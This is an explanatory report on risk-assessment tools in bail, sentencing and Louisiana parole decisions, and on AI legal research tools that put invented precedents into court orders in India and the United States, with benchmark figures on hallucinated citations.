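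Stevenson and Doleac concluded from simulations that strict compliance by judges would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young people. In practice, the tool raised young offenders' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. With full compliance the increase would have been 15 points, according to the 2019 draft, which also reported weak evidence that the racial gap would have grown. The effect on incarceration depends on how compliance is defined. The appendix covers four versions, with different sentences for low-risk offenders facing prison and for people above the cut-off. Three reduced the share of offenders incarcerated, by 7 to 19 points, and the fourth raised it by 5.

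Research on bail gives more support for following recommendations. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) found that judges who more often followed recommendations released more people and had smaller racial gaps, with no difference in reoffending. Bail has fewer aims than sentencing, so a judge gives up less by following a prediction.

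Fear of blame may explain some of the refusals in Virginia, since a tick on a form gives a judge little protection. Others occurred because a judge cannot send an offender to a drug treatment programme that the county does not have. *Risk and Resources*, which drew on 24 interviews, found that use of the tool depended partly on which alternative programmes existed locally.

### Cover for release and cover for detention

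Under Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders, a high score raised the top of the recommended sentencing range by 50, 100 or 300 per cent, while a low score had no formal effect. Yet sentences for rape fell on average after judges began receiving the scores, because reductions for low scorers outweighed increases for high scorers. Nobody had intended this result.

Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges a "political shield". Many of the judges they interviewed said that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for the judge than holding someone who would not have reoffended. Stevenson and Doleac call this the Willie Horton hypothesis, after an offender whose case featured in political attack advertisements in the 1980s. They offer it as a possibility, and judges may instead have concluded that sex offenders were less dangerous than they had thought. Sentences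 for sexual assault rose sharply over the same period, but the state had also raised the bottom of the recommended range for that offense, which made leniency harder to justify.

A recommendation can give the same protection to a judge who wants to be harsh. Kentucky offers no evidence of this because its law never recommended detention. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* examines bail judges who face competitive partisan elections. Just before a vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Soon after the vote, their behavior returned to normal, and rates of pretrial misconduct hardly changed. The tool's accuracy does not vary with the electoral calendar, so these judges were probably responding to public scrutiny. This differs from automation bias because a judge can follow a score for protection without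 believing it.

Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four courts and found that they cited scores selectively, in ways that lent legitimacy to punitive decisions. Interviews cannot measure how often this happens. But a judge who cites the score when it is high and ignores it when it is low can make a personal preference look like a scientific finding, and the defendant will have trouble proving otherwise.

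A legislature that takes on the blame can still be held to account. Kentucky's lawmakers chose the cut-off of 14 points, and voters can ask them to defend it. This is fairer than Elish's moral crumple zone, in which the person nearest the machine takes the blame for everyone else's choices. But the lawmakers never considered any particular defendant, and the judge could still disagree with the recommendation.

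A rule like Kentucky's, which requires a reason only when a judge departs from the recommendation, does little harm if the tool can only recommend release. If the tool can also recommend detention, the same rule would let a judge follow that recommendation and jail someone without giving a reason, and the defendant's lawyer would have no stated reason to challenge on appeal. Courts could prevent this by requiring a reason based on the defendant's own circumstances for every detention, whatever the tool recommended. Judges could still cite the tool when they release someone.

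## Louisiana's parole law: a score that decides

Unlike the judges in Kentucky and Virginia, Louisiana's parole board can't overrule a risk rating it disagrees with. Since August 2024, state law has allowed the board to parole most prisoners only if a risk tool rates them low risk, and people rated moderate or high no longer get a hearing. Seven criminal justice experts told ProPublica and its partner Verite News, a New Orleans newsroom, that no other state uses risk scores to deny prisoners parole automatically.

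A moderate rating is enough to rule out parole, but a low rating only lets a prisoner go before the board, which can still refuse him.

### How TIGER began

The tool is called TIGER, short for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. Ed Shihadeh, a sociologist at Louisiana State University (LSU), and Keith Nordyke, a lawyer who teaches there, developed it with the state corrections department. A federal programme to help states reduce their prison populations paid $1.75 million towards the work. Nordyke told ProPublica that the aim was to find the prisoners most likely to return to prison and give them the most counselling, therapy and job training.

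The university's article *Justice Reinvestment* (2021) explains that the developers used 15 years of records on more than 100,000 people released from Louisiana's prisons. The state's previous tool had 13 questions and an accuracy of 62 per cent, which Shihadeh called "about a coin flip". At the time, about 42 per cent of released prisoners returned within five years, so a tool that predicted nobody would return would have been right about 58 per cent of the time. LSU puts TIGER's accuracy at 80 per cent or more.

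That is a real improvement, but an overall accuracy figure doesn't show how often a moderate or high rating is wrong. Suppose 400 of 1,000 prisoners would return to prison and a tool classifies 800 correctly. If its 200 errors are split evenly between the two kinds, it flags 400 people as risky and is wrong about 100 of them. A false positive takes up a few afternoons if the flag leads to an anger management class, but it can keep someone in prison for years if the flag rules out parole.

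At first, TIGER helped some prisoners get out. Andrew Hundley, convicted of a murder committed at 15, won parole in 2016 after 19 years, and his case included the low score calculated for his hearing. LSU's law students later used low scores to argue for other clients. The state began using TIGER in parole decisions generally in 2018, and board members could give the score whatever weight they liked. Some refused parole to everyone above low risk. Tony Marabella, a former judge who served on the board until 2024, told ProPublica that he cared more about a prisoner's disciplinary record and completed courses than about the score.

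### The wording of the law

Governor Jeff Landry had campaigned against early release, and in February 2024 he opened a special legislative session on crime. Senator Patrick McMath's parole bill passed the Senate on 22 February and the House on 28 February, by 72 votes to 31 according to Plural Policy's *SB 5* (2024). Landry signed it a week later as Act 11. A companion law, *Act 6 (HB 9)* (2024), ended parole for offences committed on or after 1 August 2024, with a few exceptions. Act 11 therefore mainly affects people who committed their crimes before that date.

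The current statute, the Louisiana Legislature's *RS 15:574.2*, requires a unanimous vote for parole and sets five conditions for the prisoner. He must have gone 36 months without a major disciplinary offence, completed 100 hours of pre-release classes if the prison offers them and any drug treatment that applies to him, and either finished a literacy, education or job-skills programme or earned a high school equivalency certificate. He must also have "obtained a low-risk level designation determined by a validated risk assessment instrument" that the secretary of the corrections department has approved.

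Justia's *2017 Louisiana Laws* (2017) already lists the last condition, in the same words, for some prisoners. Act 11 extended it to nearly everyone, and the legislature kept it when it amended the section twice more in 2025.

The statute makes a low rating a condition for granting parole, but it doesn't name TIGER, specify what score counts as low, or bar other prisoners from having a hearing. The corrections department applies the condition before the hearing stage. According to the Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the department sets the eligibility requirements, including "risk assessment thresholds", and the board schedules a hearing only for prisoners who meet them.

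Even a hearing that could not end in parole would let a prisoner argue that his rating rests on a mistake. Under the same statute, the board's powers and duties still include considering each prisoner's conduct, work and attitude in prison before his parole date. A lawyer could argue that the board must do this for someone with a moderate rating too.

### Calvin Alexander and Alonzo Allen

Calvin Alexander was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair when ProPublica and Verite News reported his case in April 2025. He was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence on drug charges. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade, enrolled in drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record, and his daughter had prepared a room for him in New Orleans. Two months before his September 2024 hearing, prison officials wrote to him that he was no longer eligible for parole because TIGER rated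 him a moderate risk.

Most of TIGER's inputs predate the current sentence, including the person's crimes, work history, age at first arrest, any marijuana convictions and any earlier parole revocations. Alexander had violated his parole on a 1994 drug conviction by drinking and staying out after curfew, and such violations count heavily. The score does not reflect what a prisoner has done in prison to rehabilitate himself. The statute refers to a prisoner who has "obtained" a low rating, as if it could be earned, but Alexander said officials told him he could do nothing to change his.

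The law's other conditions require good conduct, but even a prisoner with a spotless record cannot get parole without a low score.

Alonzo Allen had the same TIGER rating and a similar criminal history, but his hearing took place in 2021. He was serving 40 years for drug offences and carrying a gun, and had lost his parole twice. His prison write-ups were for contraband that included a pencil sharpener and $2 worth of sugar. The warden praised his work on his addictions and said he kept taking classes after they stopped earning him time off his sentence. A board member asked whether his rating might be wrong. Allen said it was, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Almost four years later he was sober and driving a truck full time, with no parole violations.

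The two cases show that the law took away prisoners' chance to present evidence outside the score to people who had the power to act on it. Allen had that chance. His success doesn't prove that his TIGER rating was wrong, because a moderate rating is compatible with a good chance of staying out of trouble, and reporters are more likely to choose a case that ended well.

### Seven points and eight points

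In an invented example, a tool scores prisoners from 0 to 20 and counts 7 or below as low risk. Andre has 7 points. Luis has 8 because he was first arrested at 17, a year younger than Andre. Within five years, 29% of people with Andre's score return to prison, compared with 31% of people with Luis's. Andre has done only the minimum number of classes but gets a hearing. Luis doesn't get one, even though he has spent six years teaching other prisoners to read and his warden would speak for him.

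Moving the line up by one point would give Luis a hearing, and moving it down by one point would take Andre's away, although nothing about either man has changed. Suppose the prison holds 1,000 people, of whom 400 score below 7, 100 score 7, 100 score 8, and 400 score above 8. Of those who score below 7, 20 per cent return to prison, compared with 60 per cent of those who score above 8.

| Highest score that counts as low | People who may have a hearing | People refused a hearing | Refused, but would not have returned |
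|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 400 | 600 | 300 |
| 7 | 500 | 500 | 229 |
| 8 | 600 | 400 | 160 |

The tool makes the same predictions in every row. Raising the cutoff from 7 to 8 would give hearings to 69 more people who would stay out of prison and 31 more who would not. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a needless refusal is compared with a new crime, as with New York's bail thresholds. But the board could still refuse parole to any of the 31 after a hearing, so a mistaken hearing does much less harm than a mistaken release. This makes a strict cutoff harder to justify for hearings than for releases.

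Whoever sets the cutoff therefore makes a large part of the decision. Louisiana's legislature chose the word "low" but left the department to define it. Kentucky's lawmakers, by contrast, tied their bail recommendation to risk categories that corresponded to a definite number of points. Louisiana's corrections secretary could change the prospects of thousands of prisoners without a vote in the legislature by approving a different instrument with a different cutoff.

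Officials can also remove an answer from the tool. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement used a program to assess whether a detained immigrant was dangerous or likely to abscond, and Reuters reported in 2018 that the agency had edited it so that it could no longer recommend release. In *Velesaca v. Decker* (2020), a federal judge in New York considered figures for the agency's local office, which had released about 47 per cent of people classed as low risk before June 2017 and about 3 per cent afterwards. He found that the detainees were likely to win their case and ordered the office to stop its no-release policy in the meantime. There was a human in the loop throughout, since an officer signed off on each detention and had the formal power to depart from the program's recommendation.

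### Fewer hearings and more refusals

About 13,000 people have moderate or high ratings, according to a corrections department figure reported by ProPublica. That is nearly half the state's prisoners, though some of them could not have applied for parole anyway. The parole board's annual reports show how much parole has shrunk. The figures for 2019 and 2023 come from the board's *2023 Annual Report* (2024).

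| Year | Cases heard | Paroles granted | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,071 | 1,157 | 56% |
| 2023 | 790 | 387 | 49% |
| 2024 | 343 | 71 | 21% |
| 2025 | 391 | 114 | 29% |

The score caused only part of this fall. Reforms in 2017 had made many more people eligible, and the numbers were already dropping once the board had dealt with their cases. In 2024 the board held no hearings until 20 March, while new members trained, and Act 11 applied only from August. The longer period of good conduct also excludes people. The clearest direct evidence of the score's effect is the board's own count, reported by ProPublica, of at least 70 hearings cancelled because of risk ratings between 1 August and 13 December 2024.

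The board also granted parole in a much smaller share of hearings in 2025 than in 2023. With unchanged standards, it might have been expected to grant a larger share, because TIGER had already screened out the people rated as risky. At the 2023 rate, the 391 hearings would have led to about 192 releases, 78 more than there were. A unanimous vote is harder to get, and Landry has appointed five of the seven members. Verite News' *Louisiana paroles its lowest number of prisoners in 20 years* (2026) found that two of his appointees voted for release in only about 21 per cent of cases, while the chair, an earlier governor's appointee, did so nearly twice as often.

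### Who answers for a wrong refusal?

Suppose Luis is in a Louisiana prison, would never offend again, and wants to hold someone accountable for keeping him there. He could approach the parole board, the corrections department, the university or the legislature.

The parole board cannot parole Luis with a moderate rating, and under the Louisiana Legislature's *RS 15:574.11* prisoners have no right to appeal its decisions about release. The victim's registered representative, the district attorney and the attorney general can all appeal if the board grants parole without giving proper notice of the hearing, and their appeal suspends the order. Luis can instead ask the board for a commutation, which shortens a sentence. If the board agrees to hear him, it can consider his teaching and his warden's support. He then needs four favourable votes and the governor's approval. The board expects more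 such applications as the parole rules take full effect, but a commutation application is a request for mercy and doesn't require anyone to justify Luis's rating.

The corrections department bears more responsibility, because it approves the tool, sets the threshold and holds the records. A prisoner can file an internal grievance and then ask a court to review the department's answer. Chutz (2024), a Louisiana appeal judge, describes a prisoner who took this route to dispute the parole eligibility date on his record and lost in both courts. If Luis's file listed two parole revocations instead of one, the same procedure might get the record corrected and the score recalculated. But he would need to know what the tool counts to find such an error. Alexander, who cannot read or write, dictated to a fellow prisoner that they had "no idea" how the scores worked. If every entry is correct, Luis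 has no obvious way to argue that the rating is still wrong about him.

Any lawsuit about parole must also go to a court in East Baton Rouge. In March 2026, in *Clifford McGraw v. Tim Hooper, Warden*, the Louisiana Supreme Court overturned a New Orleans judge's order to release a man who had been in prison since the 1970s. Nobody disputed that he was eligible for parole, but the justices held that the judge had no jurisdiction to decide whether he should get it. They treated his case as an application that the parole board must consider. So even a prisoner who wins in the right court will probably get at most a hearing.

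Louisiana State University has no formal role in the refusal. Luis could write to its researchers and ask how often people with his score return to prison, but they cannot change his rating or order a hearing. It is fair to ask them to publish TIGER's error rates, including separate rates for Black and white prisoners. Nordyke has said that the state is not using the tool as its creators intended. This is a reasonable defence for a developer, but it does not help Luis.

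The word "validated" in the statute could be more useful to him. That requirement resembles the duty to use accurate information that Canada's Supreme Court enforced in *Ewert*. A court could ask whether research that supports TIGER as a guide to treatment also supports it as a bar to parole. But the statute doesn't say what validation requires or who must prove it.

The legislature answers to voters, and people in prison for a felony cannot vote. Those who can vote may notice the cost. Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara (2026), in *Louisiana’s Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More*, report that lawmakers approved a corrections budget of $816.8 million for the 2027 fiscal year. A year in a state prison costs about $37,000 per person, according to Verite News, compared with about $2,200 for parole supervision. These figures might persuade voters to support repealing the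 law, but they don't help anyone show that a particular refusal was wrong.

A court could strike the rule down. The US Constitution forbids laws that increase the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it, and Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told ProPublica that Act 11 appears to do so. In *Garner v. Jones* (2000), the US Supreme Court said that a change to a parole rule can violate this ban if it creates a significant risk of longer imprisonment. A prisoner like Alexander has a serious argument, since Allen still had some chance of release in 2021 with the same moderate rating that now rules out parole for Alexander. The state could reply that parole was always discretionary and that the board might have refused him anyway. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the low-risk condition.

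So each body can say that another is responsible. The board must follow the law, the lawmakers left the threshold to the department, the department is legally required to use a risk tool, and the tool's developers designed it for something else. When ProPublica asked for explanations, the department did not answer questions about TIGER, McMath declined an interview, and board policy prevented the members from commenting. None of them had to answer a journalist, but there is an accountability gap because Alexander has no forum where any of them must justify his rating.

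### The case for the rule

Louisiana's lawmakers passed the rule in a public, recorded vote, and the governor who signed it had promised voters a tougher policy. The board's 2025 report defends the reforms as the will of the state's citizens. That argument is serious, because in a democracy elected representatives should decide how much risk the public accepts. But lawmakers voted for a label and let an appointed official decide what it means. They could have written the error rates they would tolerate into the law, so that voters could judge that choice.

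McMath also told senators that the board was hearing too many hopeless applications while the most deserving prisoners waited. ProPublica answers that the number of cases heard fell by 40 per cent between 2016 and 2023. This weakens his argument but doesn't refute it, because a queue can grow while the board hears fewer cases. Louisiana could have moved prisoners with a low rating to the front of the queue without removing everyone else.

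Defenders can also say that fixed rules are nothing new. A mandatory minimum sentence prevents a judge from considering a defendant's character, and Act 6 abolished parole for future offenders, which is harsher than making it depend on a score. It seems odd that a state may abolish parole but not restrict it. But a mandatory sentence depends on a crime that the defendant admitted or the prosecution proved, and he could have known the penalty beforehand. Future offenders can also know about Act 6, since it applies only to later crimes. Alexander lost his parole hearing because of a prediction, based partly on his work history, under a rule made years after his sentence. The Wisconsin court in *Loomis* would not let a score determine a sentence, though its ruling doesn't bind Louisiana or cover parole.

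TIGER's inputs raise another problem, which a mandatory sentence only partly avoids. Megan Stevenson, the economist who studied Kentucky and Virginia, told ProPublica that counting past employment makes poor people less eligible for parole than richer people. She also objected to counting drug convictions, which, like the arrests in the COMPAS data, partly reflect where police patrol. Her argument is a good reason to expect unequal results from TIGER, but measuring the inequality would require the tool's actual error rates.

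The most persuasive defence is that parole boards make bad decisions too. In the New York parole study mentioned earlier, Hannah Laqueur and Ryan Copus found that the board had refused many low-risk people. Louisiana's board assigns members to panels at random, so a prisoner's chances depend on who is sitting. In July 2025, Tyrone Charles, who had served three decades for an armed robbery, was denied parole by one vote. Steve Prator, a former chief of the police department that investigated the robbery, cast that vote.

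Laqueur and Copus's finding supports a different law from the one Louisiana passed. They ranked prisoners by predicted risk to show how many more the board could release. Louisiana uses predictions only to refuse people, and sends the rest to a board that may refuse them for its own reasons. A low-risk prisoner can be refused parole because of an error by the tool or by a single board member. If lawmakers distrusted the board's judgement, they could have required it to release people rated low-risk unless it gave a good reason not to, much as Kentucky recommended release for most people awaiting trial.

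The rule may still prevent some crimes by keeping people in prison who are presumably more likely to reoffend. For many, though, it only postpones release. Louisiana's "good time" law takes time off a sentence, and the state must free many prisoners early under it regardless of their risk score. In 2024 about 15,700 people were under supervision after good-time release and about 2,400 after parole, according to the board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). The board has begun to review people with moderate and high ratings shortly before their good-time release so that it can add conditions to their supervision. Its members may therefore read Luis's file once they can no longer decide when he is released.

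## Invented precedents in court orders: how legal research tools work and fail

Software that finds and summarises past rulings can put false law into a judge's reasons, even though it looks safer than a risk score. In August 2025 a trial judge in Vijayawada, in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, cited four rulings that an AI tool had made up. Each was a fabricated precedent, meaning a ruling or quotation that a language model invented and presented as real.

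The case was a land dispute, so nobody risked jail, but a judge could use the same tool to write a bail order. India's courts had to decide what happens to a decision that cites nonexistent law.

### The Vijayawada order

The trial court had sent a lawyer, known as an advocate commissioner, to inspect the disputed land and report on it. The defendants asked the judge to strike out the report, alleging that the commissioner had colluded with the other side and had inspected the land without a surveyor, despite a direction from the state's High Court. The judge found no concrete evidence of collusion and refused. She cited four rulings, supposedly from a well-known series of Supreme Court reports, including one dated 1071, almost nine centuries before the court existed.

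The defendants' lawyer searched for the rulings by citation and by the parties' names and found none of them. When the High Court asked the judge to explain, she said that she had used an AI tool for the first time and had believed the rulings were genuine. She had since looked for them in law journals and official databases but had not found them.

The Andhra Pradesh High Court accepted her explanation and left her decision in place. In its order on *Civil Revision Petition No. 2487 of 2025*, it reasoned that a non-existent citation is no ground for setting a decision aside if the judge chose the correct legal principles and applied them correctly to the facts.

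India's Supreme Court took a harsher view in *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao* (2026). On 27 February, two judges declared that a decision based on fake rulings is misconduct, not merely an error. They told the trial court not to act on the commissioner's report for the time being, and asked the government's senior law officers and the Bar Council of India to respond on the wider issue.

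The same two judges went further in July in an insolvency case, *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026). A tribunal had supported its order with six rulings. Three did not exist. The other three were real, but the tribunal attributed invented paragraphs to them and cited one under the wrong name. An appeal tribunal repeated all six citations without noticing the errors. The Supreme Court set both decisions aside and held that a ruling which relies on such material is "no decision in the eyes of the law", even if the material had only an indirect bearing on the result. The case went back to the first tribunal for a new decision.

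The High Court's approach partly resembles the Loomis case, where the judge said the sentence would have been the same without the risk score. The High Court's approach is easier to defend because an appeal court can check whether a judge got the law right without guessing what influenced her. It would work less well for bail, where a judge weighs several facts and more than one outcome may be lawful, so an appeal court may be unable to tell whether an invented ruling changed the decision.

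The Supreme Court's rule avoids that problem but could punish a person for someone else's mistake. Suppose a judge rightly releases Martin, the roofer in the hypothetical burglary case, and cites one fake ruling alongside several good reasons. If the order counts as no decision, Martin could go back to jail. In the insolvency case, the Supreme Court told the parties to keep things as they were until the new decision. A criminal court that sets aside a release because of a fake citation should likewise leave the person free until a new hearing.

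### From a question to a draft

Legal research software usually works in several steps, and different steps introduce different mistakes. Suppose Martin's lawyer asks a tool whether a court may refuse bail because the accused has no fixed address. In this invented jurisdiction, a 1994 decision allowed this, but a 2012 decision overruled it. A 2019 decision added that a friend's home counts as an address if the friend confirms the arrangement in writing.

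The software first turns the question into a search. One method looks for rulings that contain the same words and gives more weight to rare words. Another converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. A word search for "no fixed address" could miss the 2019 ruling if the ruling uses the term "temporary accommodation" instead. A search by meaning would be more likely to find it, but might also return eviction cases.

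Next, the software ranks the results, usually by how closely they match the question. A ruling's date and court may also affect its rank. Only the top results go on to the next step, so if the tool passes on ten rulings and the 2019 ruling ranks thirtieth, Martin's lawyer never sees it.

The third step is to check whether each ruling is still good law. Lawyers do this with a citator, a database that records how later courts have treated a decision. The 1994 ruling might match the question better than any other, and without a citator the tool could present it as current.

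A language model then summarises the rulings. If its summary of the 2019 ruling leaves out the need for written confirmation, Martin's lawyer may arrive at the hearing without a letter from the friend.

Finally, the model may draft an argument or an order. Language models write by predicting which words are likely to come next, so they can produce a plausible case name, year and page number for a ruling that does not exist. Many legal products try to prevent this with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which gives the model the retrieved rulings and instructs it to answer from them. This reduces invention, but the model can still make up a citation or attribute invented words to a real judgment.

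| Error | Where it enters | How someone can find it |
|---|---|---|
| A relevant ruling left out | Searching or ranking | Run a different search, or already know the ruling |
| An overruled case presented as current | Checking | Look the case up in a citator |
| A real case misdescribed | Summarising or drafting | Read the case |
| An invented case or quotation | Drafting | Look up the citation and search for the quoted words |

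### How often the tools are wrong

The best-known test of commercial research tools, the Stanford study *Hallucination-Free* (Magesh et al., 2025), examined Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, whose makers had said that RAG largely prevented invented answers. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* reported that the tools made fewer errors than GPT-4, a general-purpose model, but still gave false or unsupported answers to at least one query in six. In an example from LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?*, Lexis+ AI described a rule as good law and cited the case that had overruled it. Both companies have since released newer products, so the figure is weak evidence about the tools lawyers use today.

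In a later test, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), AI products did better than lawyers at legal research. Large American law firms helped write the 200 questions. Three legal products and ChatGPT answered them, as did lawyers who could use any research tool except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. Accuracy counted for half of the score, source quality for 40 per cent and presentation for the rest. The AI products scored 74 to 78 per cent and the lawyers 69 per cent. The products did better on three-quarters of the questions, but the lawyers had an advantage where a question depended on context or judgement.

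This is good evidence that AI research can match ordinary legal work and that unaided lawyers make plenty of mistakes. But companies could withdraw their products before publication, which may have made the results look better than they should. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) lists only smaller legal vendors as participants, not Thomson Reuters or LexisNexis. The questions came from private practice. The AI products scored about 80 per cent on accuracy when they gave an answer, so a judge who relied on them without checking would still be wrong fairly often.

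Invented citations are more common when a model works from memory. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested eight versions of ChatGPT that had each been the default for free users. They gave them 92 requests to draft documents like the filings in which courts had found fake citations. They then checked more than 8,000 citations, counting one as false if the case did not exist or if the name and reference belonged to different cases. About 25 per cent were false in the earliest versions and 1.23 per cent in the best version from 2024, but the rate rose to 6.57 per cent in GPT-5.1. At that rate, a document with 15 citations would contain about one false citation on average. The newer versions also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

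Naming the right precedents from memory is harder still. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) gave 21 models the facts and legal issues of real American cases and asked which precedents applied. The best model scored 6.8 out of 100. The scoring was strict, since models got credit only for precedents the original court had cited, and others might have been just as good. It is more worrying for a court that, in their low-scoring answers, 20 of the 21 models named specific cases more than 94 per cent of the time and seldom said they didn't know. Telling the models to admit uncertainty reduced the number of misleading answers but did not produce more correct ones.

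Precedents also seem harder for models than statutes. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked references to law in models' exam answers and found errors in 66.9 per cent of references to precedents, compared with 14.8 per cent of references to statutes. Criminal procedure, which governs arrest and bail, had the highest overall error rate of any subject, at 41.4 per cent. The models cited few sources in that subject, so the figure is less certain than the others.

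Adding a search engine helps, but how much depends on the language model it is paired with. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight RAG systems on 317 questions about European data protection law and a national civil code. The best system, which combined keyword search with GPT-5, made at least one unsupported claim in 20 per cent of its answers on data protection and 8 per cent on the civil code. The worst systems did so in nearly half of their answers.

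The best system's error rate is much lower per claim than per answer. About 1.5 per cent of its claims on data protection were unsupported, but its answers contained 18 claims on average. If each claim had an independent 1.5 per cent chance of being unsupported, about 24 per cent of such answers would contain at least one unsupported claim. The actual share was a little lower, partly because some answers contained several. If a long answer contains one unsupported claim, a lawyer who checks only two or three claims will probably miss it.

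AI can also do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real appeal briefs and asked models to find them. With access to case databases and the web, GPT-5 found 84 per cent of the errors, but fewer than half of the passages it flagged were wrong. Claude Opus 4.8, in a different set-up, found 63 per cent of the errors, and about 76 per cent of the passages it flagged were wrong. Most of the systems were good at spotting cases that did not exist. Wrong page references were the hardest to catch, partly because free databases often lack page numbers. The checkers also found more than ten citation errors that lawyers had made in the original briefs, which were written before language models were in common use.

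None of these studies was designed around bail or sentencing, and AI companies have replaced most of the models they tested. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) similarly complains that studies in the field appear slowly, measure different tasks and test tools that soon change. A court that wants to know how reliable its tool is on bail law would have to test the current version on bail questions and repeat the test after each major update.

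### Does it save time?

Supporters expect research tools to save time, but there is little published evidence of how much. Vals AI timed the products from receiving a question to the last word of the answer, and the lawyers reported their own times. That comparison leaves out the time it takes to check a product's answer before using it in court.

Liu and colleagues cite cases in which lawyers blamed lack of time for failing to verify citations, which left opposing lawyers, clerks and judges to do it. Drafting also becomes easier, so courts may receive more and longer filings. A tool could therefore save a lawyer an hour but take up more than an hour of the court's time.

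### The withdrawn American orders

In 2025 two US federal judges withdrew orders after the parties pointed out errors. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had ruled in a securities lawsuit. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI* (2025), Neals's order contained quotations that did not appear in the cases it cited, and Wingate's referred to parties, allegations and quotations that had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

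Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both judges whether they or their staff had used AI. In their replies that October, both said staff had used it and the orders had gone out before the usual review. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from public information in the court file. His chambers normally put every draft through several levels of review, including software that checks citations. Neals said a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission. He had banned AI only verbally, and Fox News' *Federal judges acknowledge court ruling errors* quotes him as saying he had now put the ban in writing.

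The judges explained what had happened and corrected it, but their explanations show that a judge's signature identifies who must answer for an order without proving that the judge checked it. Grassley also asked the judges to put the original orders back on the public record. If a court replaces a faulty order and removes the original, nobody outside the case can study what went wrong.

### An appeal against a prison sentence

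Fabricated quotations reached a case about imprisonment in *United States v. Farris*, which the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit decided in April 2026. John Farris was challenging his prison sentence through a court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe. Howe's office drafted the briefs with CoCounsel, a product from the company behind Westlaw.

The briefs contained three quotations that the judges could not find in any legal authority. They also misdescribed two real precedents on a sentencing rule that increases the penalty for people who led or managed a crime. In one, the court had upheld such an increase, but the brief said it had reversed it. In the other, the court had reversed the increase, but on a narrow point about counting that was irrelevant to Farris. Howe, who had practised for 40 years without being disciplined, admitted that he had not adequately checked the drafts.

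The judges caught the errors themselves, according to Reed Smith's *What happens when artificial intelligence meets legal briefs*. They removed Howe from the case, refused to pay him and left open the possibility of further discipline. They did not rule on the sentence. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1572* records that a new lawyer had to start the briefing again, more than five months after Howe filed his main brief. If Farris's sentence is too long, that delay also harms him, although he was not at fault for it.

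The case also shows that buying a specialist product is no substitute for reading the rulings. A search for the two case names would have found both, but only someone who read the rulings would have noticed that they didn't support the argument.

Invented rulings about detention can also turn up in other kinds of case. The Andhra Pradesh High Court's order describes an English dispute between Venkateshwarlu Bandla and the Solicitors Regulation Authority. Bandla cited a supposed parole ruling that courts must make allowances for mental illness when someone misses a deadline. The regulator's lawyers could not find the ruling, and Bandla eventually admitted that he had never checked it. The lawyers listed 27 suspect citations, though the judge thought they had wrongly criticised two of them. Because checkers can make mistakes, a court should give the person who cited a case a chance to produce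 it.

### Why a false citation is easier to answer for

A false citation can do as much harm as a misleading risk score, but it is much easier to challenge. Eric Loomis could not check how COMPAS had weighed his answers. If a judge cites an invented ruling to refuse Martin bail, his lawyer can search for the ruling and report that it doesn't exist. The lawyer doesn't need access to the tool, an expert witness or statistics about other defendants.

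A named judge has also signed the order. In the Vijayawada case, the High Court could ask the judge where the rulings had come from, and she had to reply. LiveLaw's *AI Cannot Replace Judicial Verification* reports that the High Court of Jammu & Kashmir and Ladakh, after finding problems with precedents in an order about a school employee, held that responsibility for the accuracy of an order always rests with the judge who wrote it. Under that rule, the judge is responsible whether the mistake came from a clerk, an intern or a program.

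The Vijayawada defendants therefore had every part of accountability except settled consequences, which the Supreme Court is still deciding. India is also preparing regulations on AI use in courts.

But this protection depends on someone doing the check. The six false citations in the Indian insolvency case got past an appeal tribunal before the losing side's lawyer exposed them in the Supreme Court. A misdescribed precedent is easier to overlook than an invented one because a quick search confirms that the case exists. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests should therefore measure whether a source supports the legal claim for the court, date and type of proceeding in question.

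### Missing rulings and missing lawyers

An omitted precedent is harder to detect than a false one. Suppose the tool never shows Martin's judge the 2019 ruling about staying with friends. She refuses bail and cites three real cases, all accurately described and still good law. Checking her citations would reveal no error, but Martin stays in jail because nobody mentioned the 2019 ruling.

Opposing lawyers are the traditional safeguard, since each side has a reason to look for rulings the other left out. That works less well if the prosecutor, the defence lawyer and the judge all use the same product, because they may all miss the same case. Courts could reduce this risk by recording the question asked, the version of the tool and the rulings it returned, so that an appeal lawyer could repeat the search with a different tool. They could also require judges to search for similar cases, as China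 does for some decisions, but a compulsory search can still miss rulings that are absent from the database or ranked too low.

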